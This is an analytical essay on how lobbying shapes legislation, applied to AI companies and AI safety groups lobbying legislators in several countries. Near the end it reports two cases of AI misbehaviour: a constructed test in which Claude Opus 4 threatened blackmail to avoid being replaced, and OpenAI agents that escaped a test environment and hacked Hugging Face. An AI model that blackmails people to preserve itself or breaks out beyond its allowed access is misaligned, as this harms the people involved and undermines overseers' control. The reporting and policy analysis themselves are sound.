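Lobbying can turn a legislator against her district only if the groups that lobby her want something different from what her voters want. Serlin and You tested this, using lobbyists' campaign donations as a substitute for records of contact. For each of a group's lobbyists, they multiplied the number of reports in which the group named that lobbyist on an issue by the number of donations the lobbyist made to a legislator, then added up the results. For example, a lobbyist whom ExxonMobil employed on environmental issues in 2013 donated to Senator Tim Kaine that year, so the data include a connection between ExxonMobil and Kaine.

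The lobbyist may never have discussed ExxonMobil with Kaine's office, and the measure omits lobbyists who don't donate. Donations also tend to go to allies, which could make groups and districts look more closely matched than they are. However, groups with more connections to a legislator were more likely to lobby on bills that the legislator sponsored, which supports the measure.

By this measure, groups tend to lobby legislators whose voters lean toward the groups' positions. Where voters were one standard deviation more conservative on an issue, the groups lobbying their representative were about a quarter of a standard deviation more conservative. When Serlin and You followed the same legislators over time, the difference fell to a tenth of a standard deviation.

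They then estimated how legislators would have voted without lobbying, based on each legislator's ideology and the content of each bill. The effects were largest on healthcare, where 10 percent more groups lobbying for a bill raised a legislator's chance of supporting it by only about 0.2 percentage points. In simulations, district opinion correctly predicted 74.33 percent of votes with lobbying and 74.30 percent without it. Lobbying moved votes slightly towards district opinion, but the difference is so small that it is safer to conclude that lobbying hardly affected votes.

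Lobbying does sometimes distort representation. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Serlin and You found that it weakened the link between district opinion and votes on trade, because pro-business groups lobbied the representatives of conservative districts that favoured protection. They also cite a Swiss study in which Nathalie Giger and Heike Klüver compared legislators' votes with referendum results. Legislators lobbied by industry associations and similar groups were more likely to vote against their constituents, while those lobbied by groups such as environmentalists were less likely to.

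If the subsidy theory is right, studies of votes will miss most of lobbying's effect. Suppose Lind's voters want help for rural hospitals, and a colleague's voters want help for people who care for elderly relatives, a cause with no funded group behind it. Both legislators always vote as their districts wish. Lind's bill reaches the floor because the hospital association helped draft it, but her colleague's bill is never written, so there is no vote on it to study. Serlin and You accept that lobbying could make Congress as a whole less representative in this way, even if each member votes as their district wishes.

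Money can also reduce an ally's effort without changing his vote. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about a political ally who voted the right way on a bill but "did not twist arms", because he hoped to raise money from the technology companies on the other side.

### What each theory implies for reform

| Remedy | If groups trade favours for votes or effort | If groups persuade | If groups help allies |
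|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing contacts with legislators | Makes deals easier to spot | Shows who informed a legislator before she endorsed a bill | Shows which causes get help, but exposes no wrongdoing |
| Lower contribution limits | Reduce what groups can pay | Little direct effect | Little effect, unless donations buy the access needed to offer help |
| More legislative staff | Little effect on votes, but free help with work is worth less as a favour | Helps offices check claims | Gives more time to every issue, including those no group funds |
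| Public sources of expertise | Little effect | Offer an alternative to biased sources | Replace some of the analysis, but not the political intelligence |

Disclosure would help most if the problem were secret deals. Lessig lists transparency among the "reforms that won't reform", and the subsidy theory gives another reason to doubt that it would work, since a record of Lind's meetings would not show which constituents her office neglected. But such a record would let researchers measure actual contacts instead of donations. Disclosing who drafted a bill would also help busy legislators avoid sponsoring bills they disagree with.

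Slightly lower contribution limits would probably change little, because the typical PAC contribution was already far below the legal maximum, according to Hall and Deardorff. Lessig's stronger argument for changing campaign finance is that fundraising takes up legislators' time. He cites estimates that members spend 30 to 70 percent of their time raising money, and Senator Fritz Hollings recalled having to collect $30,000 every week for six years. Less fundraising would give legislators more time for all their issues. But lower limits alone could make them spend more time fundraising, since they would need more donors to raise the same amount.

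If the subsidy theory is right, hiring more staff is the most promising of these remedies. Ten free hours from the hospital association add 10 percent to the work of an office with 100 staff hours, but only 5 percent to the work of an office with 200. The legislator can also assign her own staff to causes that have no lobbyist. Wealthy groups could respond by offering more help, so extra staff would reduce the inequality without removing it.

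Public expertise could include information about voters as well as policy. Serlin and You cite a field experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson in which legislators who received survey results from their districts became more likely to vote with local opinion. A nonpartisan agency could supply such surveys to every office, but it couldn't plan one side's strategy or write its speeches, so allied legislators would still want lobbyists for that work.

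Hasen (2012), reviewing Lessig's book in the Harvard Law Review, doubts that even a full set of reforms would fix Washington. He argues that on prominent questions such as immigration, partisanship and the many points at which opponents can block a bill are bigger obstacles than money. Reform would then matter mostly for less prominent bills, where Lessig also thinks special interests most easily get their way.

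## What AI companies and AI safety groups supply to legislators

Legislators know little about AI, so a specialist's help should be very useful to them. In December 2024, an American advocate met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a member's district office asked the same advocate for something explaining what a data centre is. García Martínez (2026) quotes these stories in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* and describes a similar shortage in Britain, where a legislator often has a team of two to five people to cover every subject.

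AI companies offer to fill this gap, and so do AI safety groups, non-profit organisations that advocate rules to reduce severe risks from AI.

### What the companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

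Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Many smaller companies have joined them. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter, and that over 100 organisations hired lobbyists for the first time. A Public Citizen report described in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, mostly for corporate interests.

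Some of this money pays for lobbying on issues other than AI safety rules. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists also worked on online child safety, privacy and energy, and Anthropic's worked on military procurement and AI in health care, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, as well as members of both chambers of Congress. In the same quarter, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline.

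Accounts of particular bills, trips and briefings show more clearly what lobbyists supply. The table sorts documented examples by the three kinds of help in Hall and Deardorff's theory.

| Kind of help | Companies and their associations | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Three days of briefings in Austin for a dozen congressional aides | 140 introductory briefings for UK legislators and their staff; a written guide to amendments to a California bill |
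| Political intelligence | Objections to early drafts of a California bill, which told its author what the industry would oppose | Advice to UK legislators on what they could do next in Parliament |
| Labour | No draft text that public records confirm | Sponsorship of two California bills and testimony for one of them; a UK bill and help with an amendment; fellows who work in government offices |

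Companies may draft legislation without leaving a public record. California publishes the names of a bill's outside sponsors but lets legislators keep their correspondence secret, so there is a record of which groups proposed a bill, but not necessarily of which companies suggested changes to it. Political intelligence from either side is even harder to trace, because most of it is probably shared in conversation.

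### Three days in Austin

In May 2026 the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for tours, dinners and briefings. Its parent is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that want a federal law to override state AI rules. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the majority whip, Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force.

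Four days after the aides came home, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. It would require large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year and would stop states from passing new AI regulations for three years. The trade association praised the draft, and the watchdog group Public Citizen attacked it for taking power from the states.

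According to Shaw's headline, some of the aides on the trip were drafting a federal bill. Most of its 269 pages must have been written before the aides left for Texas, because nobody drafts that much legislation in four days. The trip could still have affected late changes, or how the aides later advised their bosses. No public evidence shows that the companies supplied any of the bill's wording.

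The briefings count as analysis in the subsidy theory, but the free trip could also count as a favour, as could free trips to ALEC's conferences. The dinners may also have won some goodwill, as the restaurant meetings in California seemed to.

Most of the guests came from offices that control what happens to AI bills, and Hall and Deardorff expect groups to favour such productive offices. They also expect groups to favour allies, but Lieu is not an obvious ally of companies that want light regulation, since he signed a public statement in 2023 that treated extinction from AI as a serious risk. The organisers may have cared more about legislators' power than their views, or hoped to change some minds.

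### Who wrote California's bills

The most detailed official records of safety groups' work come from California, where a bill's "sponsor" can be an outside group, as in Kroeger's research.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. When Wiener amended the bill that August, Nathan Calvin, the action fund's senior policy counsel, published a guide to the changes, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin credits the changes to conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups. Such a guide saves the senator's aides from writing one and helps persuade the bill's critics.

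Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and set up a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their report. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a summary for the final votes, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project under the heading "source". A CalMatters transcript shows that people from two of those groups testified beside Wiener when he presented the bill to an Assembly committee.

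This evidence fits the subsidy theory well, though it doesn't establish how much of the text the groups wrote. Wiener was a strong ally who had already fought for a more demanding bill, so he didn't need persuading, and the sponsors helped him try again.

The theory is less useful for explaining what happened to the bill afterwards. Legislators narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", according to the official September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year. They also made some incidents reportable only if they caused harm. For example, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work,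 only if the theft led to death or injury.

Hall and Deardorff predict that groups will not lobby their opponents, but technology lobbyists took their complaints directly to Wiener, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). They may have influenced him without changing his mind about AI risk. After one veto, he had good reason to fear another, and three of the business associations had officially declared that they would oppose the bill unless he amended it. This was closer to an exchange than a subsidy, although the lobbyists offered to drop their opposition rather than to give money.

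The American Prospect reports that OpenAI and other large technology firms were involved in the changes. The Public Press tried to find out who had requested or drafted them, but Wiener didn't answer its request for records and the Legislature refused to release any.

### How the text reached New York

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) credits it to State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, but that credit doesn't show how much outside help they had with the drafting. New York's governor can propose edits before signing a bill, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to people who had seen the document and spoke to Axios for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes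 to AI bill* (2025).

Hochul signed the act on December 19 after its sponsors agreed to revise it. The amendment they introduced in January was 455 lines long, more than twice as long as the original. The Public Press found that its industry-friendly provisions matched California's text by about 95 percent. The amendment cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

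Software that detects copied bills would easily match Hochul's version of the RAISE Act to California's SB 53, but it couldn't identify the author. Safety groups had sponsored SB 53, legislators had weakened it to satisfy business groups, and Hochul then used it to replace the stricter RAISE Act. Even New York's technology lobby may not have wanted this result. Sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* say the lobby had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and that Hochul's edits went further than it had asked.

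The American Innovators Network, an opponent of the act backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election while she was deciding on the act. Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser that drew AI experts and engineers and brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from the president of the state's technology lobby and an investor who funds a political group opposed to the act.

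Even Hall and Deardorff expect groups to approach an undecided member directly before a close vote. A governor with a deadline to sign or veto one bill is in a similar position, so it is not surprising that both sides lobbied Hochul, or that they relied more on contributions than on analysis.

In October 2026 Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill, which would require state-licensed examiners to check companies' safety practices and let the state limit the computing power that developers use. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, reports that Encode welcomed the bill. Ben Snyder, the group's director of state policy, explained to her why outside examiners need the same technical background as company researchers. An ally like Gounardes is valuable to an advocacy group partly because he will reintroduce provisions he had to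 give up in the first bill.

### Briefing a parliament from scratch

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, had no contacts in the British parliament when it began asking for meetings. García Martínez, who leads this work, held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Legislators attended 126 in person, and only staff came to the other 14. About two fifths of the sample came from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords, and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

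ControlAI asked each legislator to support a statement that describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, cites experts' warnings about extinction, and calls for binding regulation. The first aides and members who saw it predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

By May 2026, 125 legislators had signed. About three full-time staff did the work, and roughly 48.5 percent of legislators who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. These figures come from lgonza (2026), an assessment by members of Torchbearer Community, who disclose their group's collaboration with ControlAI as a conflict of interest.

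Direct persuasion seems to have worked far better for ControlAI than in Camp and colleagues' experiments, but the two results aren't comparable. ControlAI had no comparison group, and a legislator who agrees to discuss extinction with a stranger is probably already curious about it. ControlAI also raised an unfamiliar subject, on which most members had no position to defend.

García Martínez says that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, they began to introduce colleagues and meetings became easier to get. The numbers give this some support. If 48.5 percent of about 160 meetings produced a signature, that accounts for at most 78 of the 125 supporters, so the others must have signed without being won over in a briefing. The assessment attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to the 10,000 emails that ControlAI's British subscribers sent. Colleagues may have recruited some of the rest, as intermediary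 theories predict, but media coverage was also growing. By July, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading the campaign through ControlAI, according to Fortune (2026).

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited legislators at one of the fastest rates, about 94 a year. That figure assumes the campaign began in December 2024. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would lower the rate to 75 a year. That is still fast for three people, but slower than the 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union, which signed up 87 members of parliament in a year.

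The assessment concludes that donors worried about extinction should give ControlAI more money. Effective altruists, who try to direct donations where they do the most good, were already reading the academic research on lobbying in 2020 to see whether lobbying was worth funding. The case for ControlAI is weakest at the step from signatures to laws. Signing takes a minute, though it carries some risk of ridicule.

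Some supporters have gone further than signing. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment with ControlAI's input that would let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and 11 members from three parties co-sponsored it. He later introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which ControlAI had drafted for him, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. But bills that individual members introduce without government support very rarely become law in Britain.

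ControlAI has begun the same work in Canada and the United States. Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits ControlAI with a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament, where two people from the organization testified. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices over about nine months. For comparison, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, though their work covered much more than AI.

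### Fellows inside government offices

Groups can supply labour more directly by paying someone to work in a legislator's office. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks, and some of its first fellows worked for senators. Its main early backer was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded AI safety research.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objects that fellows have sometimes worked on policies that matter to the movement behind their funding, such as limits on advanced chip sales to China. Other critics worried that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from regulating harms that AI was already causing. Horizon says its purpose is to build a supply of public servants who understand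 technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). On this view, a fellow fills a gap in the office's knowledge and works for the legislator.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a fellow can change what an office does without pushing an agenda. Suppose Representative Lind gets a fellow for 40 hours a week. A fellow who can do any job raises her office's weekly work on AI test reporting from 10 hours to 14, while a fellow who is useful only on AI raises it to at least 40. The specialist is therefore a much better investment for a funder who cares about AI, and constituents who would have preferred help with something else have no fellow to offer her office.

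A fellow may also be more persuasive than a lobbyist, as the caucus staffer in Zelizer's experiments seemed to be. Colleagues may treat a fellow as one of their own, which is helpful if the advice is good but concerning if they don't know who pays the fellow's salary.

### Do both sides work mainly with allies?

Safety groups gave their most resource-intensive help to a few committed legislators, as the subsidy theory predicts. Wiener carried two of the groups' bills, and Sobel introduced both an amendment and a bill that ControlAI had worked on. But ControlAI held most of its meetings with people who had taken no position, even though no vote was coming. Hall and Deardorff expect groups to do this only before a close public vote.

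Their theory assumes that a legislature already contains allies, but on extinction risk there were almost none. The assessment of ControlAI found that only one sitting legislator anywhere, Lieu, had signed a public statement about it before the campaign began. A group in that position has to create or find allies before it can help them. Asking for a signature does some of both, because it may change a legislator's mind and it shows the group who is likely to use a draft amendment. A campaign can therefore begin with persuasion and move on to subsidy. As an issue becomes familiar, groups will probably spend less time on cold introductions and more on drafting.

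Companies are harder to assess from disclosure reports, but the other available evidence suggests that they lobby the people with the most power. In Britain, according to the assessment, industry had more than 530 recorded meetings with ministers on AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the department for science and technology, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting and concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament. The government controls most legislation in Britain, so a minister's effort achieves far more than a backbencher's. The companies' choice therefore fits the productivity part of the theory, but it also fits persuasion and exchange, which both give companies a reason to approach whoever makes the decision.

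### Access without election money

ControlAI's experience in Britain is reasonably good evidence for Hall and Deardorff's prediction that groups can get access without campaign money or members to mobilise. Its supporters emailed legislators, but the emails seem to have produced few signatures, and its own account describes briefings rather than donations. The California bills also support the prediction, because safety groups were already sponsoring legislation there in 2024, before the large election spending of 2026.

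Later American evidence is less useful. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on races in the 2026 elections. One new organisation, Guardrails Alliance, raised $11.7 million. A member of Congress who now meets a safety group may want its analysis, or she may hope that its donors will support her or at least not oppose her. Even groups that give nothing could benefit if offices associate them with those donors. Testing the prediction would require comparing groups with and without such ties, or looking at meetings from before the money arrived.

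The AI industry has spent more than safety groups. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs want to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. The threat of a well-funded opponent can influence candidates who never receive a dollar, so this spending looks different from both a subsidy and the purchase of a particular vote. Several safety donors told Curi that they gave money because they feared this threat would silence people.

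Such threats could weaken a subsidy's effect without changing anyone's position. Lind might still vote for AI test reporting but decline to introduce the amendment a safety group drafted for her, because sponsoring it would make her a target. Bores's opponents targeted him this way when he ran for Congress, and Gounardes said they focused solely on the AI law.

### Companies that disagree

The $48 million from safety donors refutes the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO adds that some companies favour more oversight. Anthropic supported SB 53, while business associations opposed it or demanded changes. Anthropic also spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to the Public Press, which doesn't say what changes the company wanted, so its support doesn't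 rule out lobbying for easier requirements.

Because of Anthropic's position, Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total combines money from donors who want different things. Individual companies are divided too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that fought the RAISE Act. He withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. At least one OpenAI researcher gave money to the safety side.

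Baumgartner and colleagues grouped organisations by the outcome they wanted. This method puts Anthropic and the safety groups on the same side of the final vote on SB 53, although they may have disagreed over individual amendments. Positions on the federal draft from Obernolte and Trahan would be even harder to classify. A safety group might want its compulsory audits but oppose its ban on new state laws, while a technology company might want the ban but oppose the audits. Both could find an ally in the same office and offer to help with different clauses.

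## Rival accounts of the same AI risk findings

An *AI risk finding* is a test result, experiment or incident report offered as evidence that an AI system may cause harm. A company and a safety group can start from the same finding and give a legislator opposite advice. If she lacks the expertise to judge the finding, she might hope to learn the truth by hearing both sides, as a jury hears two lawyers.

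### When opposed interests bring out the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined whether competition between interested parties brings out the relevant information when that information is verifiable. They found that competition is enough under some conditions, unnecessary under others and inadequate in the rest.

Suppose Representative Ames, who has no position on AI, has to decide how much Congress should spend on testing AI models. In one test, a model had 100 chances to get around its safeguards, and Ames wants to spend $1 million for each time it succeeded. Before she hears anything, every number from 0 to 100 seems equally likely to her, so she would spend $50 million. A company and a safety group both have the results. The company wants her to spend as little as possible, and the safety group wants her to spend as much as possible.

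The company will show Ames the results if the model succeeded 30 times, and the safety group will if it succeeded 70 times. She gets the right number either way, even if she believes whatever she hears and doesn't know what either visitor wants. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition, somebody has to want the facts known, whatever they are.

If only the company has the results, it shows them to a trusting Ames when the number is below 50 and otherwise keeps quiet, so she spends $50 million when the right amount is $70 million. A more suspicious Ames would take silence to mean a number above 50, or 75 on average. But a company with a result of 60 would rather publish it than have her assume 75, so silence must mean something worse. Repeating this reasoning leads her to take silence to mean 100. This is why Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a sophisticated and well-informed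 decision-maker may not need competition.

But Ames can reason this way only if she knows that the company ran the test. If she thinks there is an even chance that it didn't, the company can hide any result above about 59, and Ames will respond to silence by spending $59 million. If the true result were 90, she would be $31 million short. (These figures were calculated for this example.) Even a rule requiring companies only to list the tests they had run would help her, because she could then ask why a result was missing.

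The subsidy theory suggests another way for competition to fail, in which each result reaches only the legislators it suits. If each side briefs only its own allies and the number is 70, the safety group tells Lind, who already wanted more testing, while the company tells its own ally nothing. If the number is 30, the company's ally hears about it and Lind doesn't. Ames may hear from nobody. Serlin and You found that opposing sides rarely lobby the same member, which makes this a realistic worry. Lind could partly fix the problem by raising the result at a hearing, where members on both sides would hear it.

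Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that an extra source can leave the listener worse off when presenting evidence takes time or money. Each party then has a reason to leave the work to somebody else.

The theory also covers only verifiable facts. Ames's rule of $1 million per success assumes she knows how much danger outside the laboratory each success represents, but nobody can verify that. Two groups can therefore agree on every number in a test report and still give her opposite accounts of what the report means, and those accounts are cheap talk.

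### Blackmail in a constructed test

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new system and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, described the experiment to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that June. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he added that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests. He also raised the main objection, calling the set-up an "extreme experimental situation" and saying that Anthropic had not yet seen such behaviour in the real world. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic's Claude AI model* also distinguishes controlled tests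 from ordinary public use.

A sceptic can also fairly call the scenario contrived, since its designers gave the model both a threat and a means of responding to it. The experiment therefore can't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in normal use, but it can show that training had not ruled the behaviour out, which is what a safety test is for. The facts were never really in dispute, and the company had published both the alarming result and the reason to be cautious about it.

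Clark used the result to argue that the United States could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China, and that Congress should maintain export controls on advanced chips, pay for federal testing of AI models and speed up the government's own use of AI. He wanted the testing to include "further afield risks like the blackmail example". In written answers after the hearing, Anthropic (2025) asked Congress to give permanent legal authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models. Export controls and government purchases could also benefit Anthropic commercially, so a legislator had some reason to discount the advice.

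Some of Clark's audience already agreed with him. He thanked the committee for its work on keeping chips out of China. According to the blogger thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened the hearing with a film clip he said showed a rogue AI army, and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require very advanced AI to follow human values and obey the law. Krishnamoorthi may have read about the blackmail tests earlier, but Clark's testimony can't have prompted the bill.

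Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican (not the hypothetical Dunn of earlier examples), seemed less settled. He asked whether an AI system might use his bank details against him. Clark tried to reassure him by pointing to the value of publishing such research, and Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer." Dunn then asked another witness, Thomas Mahnken, what mistakes Congress might make, and Mahnken named weak export controls and overregulation. Within a few minutes, Dunn had heard one argument for more testing and one for caution about regulation, though Mahnken didn't dispute the experiment. There is no sign of what Dunn did with either argument.

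Other listeners doubted Anthropic as a source. Representative Ashley Hinson asked how the company managed conflicts of interest, given that some of its senior people had held roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. thezvi, by contrast, complained that Clark was too reassuring and held back how worried Anthropic really was. It is hard to trace any bill or amendment to the tests.

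### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and announced it. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

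This finding had a real victim, so nobody could dismiss it as contrived. People argued instead about who was to blame and what Congress should do.

OpenAI presented the break-in as a warning about powerful AI in general. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told people on Capitol Hill on 29 July that he supported legislation to slow AI development. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that in September a company spokesman called the incident an important moment for AI safety and pointed to the steps OpenAI was taking. This account may well be right, but it also suits OpenAI better than the main alternative, that OpenAI was careless.

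Critics preferred that alternative. Public Citizen's coalition letter, *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), urged Congress on 31 July to open an investigation. Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had called for a hearing two days earlier, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. The letter therefore can't have won him over, but it may have helped him persuade others.

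Hugging Face, the victim, gave a third account. It reported that safeguards on the leading commercial models had hampered its defence because the models would not help with some of the work. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican and the Democrat who lead a House cybersecurity subcommittee, raised this in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They asked OpenAI for a briefing on why its controls had failed and noted that safeguards can also hinder defenders. A letter from Sen. Schiff's office (2026), which seems to refer to the same episode, warns that unreliable access to American models could drive customers to Chinese ones. The break-in thus gave legislators reasons both to tighten and to loosen limits on AI models.

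### Casar's questions

On 10 August, Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter that asked 23 questions, many in several parts, and called for hearings (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Valerie Foushee, whose legislative director had gone on the industry-funded trip to Austin, also signed it.

At least four of the questions also appear word for word under the heading "Questions Congress Should Be Asking" in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien. One is how long the models operated outside their intended environment and what data they took. Another is which internal systems a model could use to influence the training or testing of a later model.

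If Casar's staff took the questions from the memo, this is a clear legislative subsidy, since he was already demanding answers. But the memo is undated. It was probably written before late August, because it doesn't use findings published then, but that doesn't establish whether it came before the letter. The think tank could have taken the questions from Casar, or both could have used a third source.

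Covino and colleagues also point out that state laws were unlikely to force OpenAI to answer. The incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California's SB 53, which legislators had narrowed after businesses objected, and in similar laws in New York and Illinois. Congress therefore relied mostly on what OpenAI chose to disclose, as in the example where one company holds all the results.

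OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August without releasing its logs. Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and listed what was still missing, including how often models had gained unauthorised internet access and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. Casar (2026) sent Anthropic a similar complaint the same day. Anthropic had begun checking its past evaluations two days after OpenAI's admission and had found three incidents of its own. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

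Rep. Casar treated silence as a bad sign, like the suspicious version of Ames. But a company can have good reasons for withholding logs, such as trade secrets or unfixed security flaws, so the inference is weaker than in the model. As a member of the minority party, he also could not compel an answer. In a letter from his office, he and others asked the Speaker of the House for hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath.

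State officials had more power. In August, State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records or risk court sanctions, and *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced that the Alabama attorney general had issued a subpoena. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court in September under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, but a court could order the company to produce evidence that its letters to Congress left out.

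### Old bills and a new hearing

Several legislators used the break-in to promote bills they already had. In a letter published by Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026), Richard Blumenthal told Altman that the incident showed the need for mandatory independent audits, like those in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had introduced in 2025. A commentary on Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), links the incident to three House bills. One, by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Another, by Moran, would require them to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The third is the FRONTIER Act by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had published a draft federal AI law before the break-in.

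It is unclear whether the bills by Lieu and Moran came before or after the incident, but neither man was new to the subject. Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Moran had asked at the 2025 hearing about AI systems that conduct their own research.

In September Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules, with Casar as the House sponsor. This is the clearest case of legislation that followed the break-in, but ABC News reports that legislators were also reacting that week to an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the industry's conduct.

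Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Liu describes the hearing on "rogue AI" that Hawley's subcommittee then held. Altman declined to appear, and none of the witnesses Liu quotes represented a company that builds frontier models.

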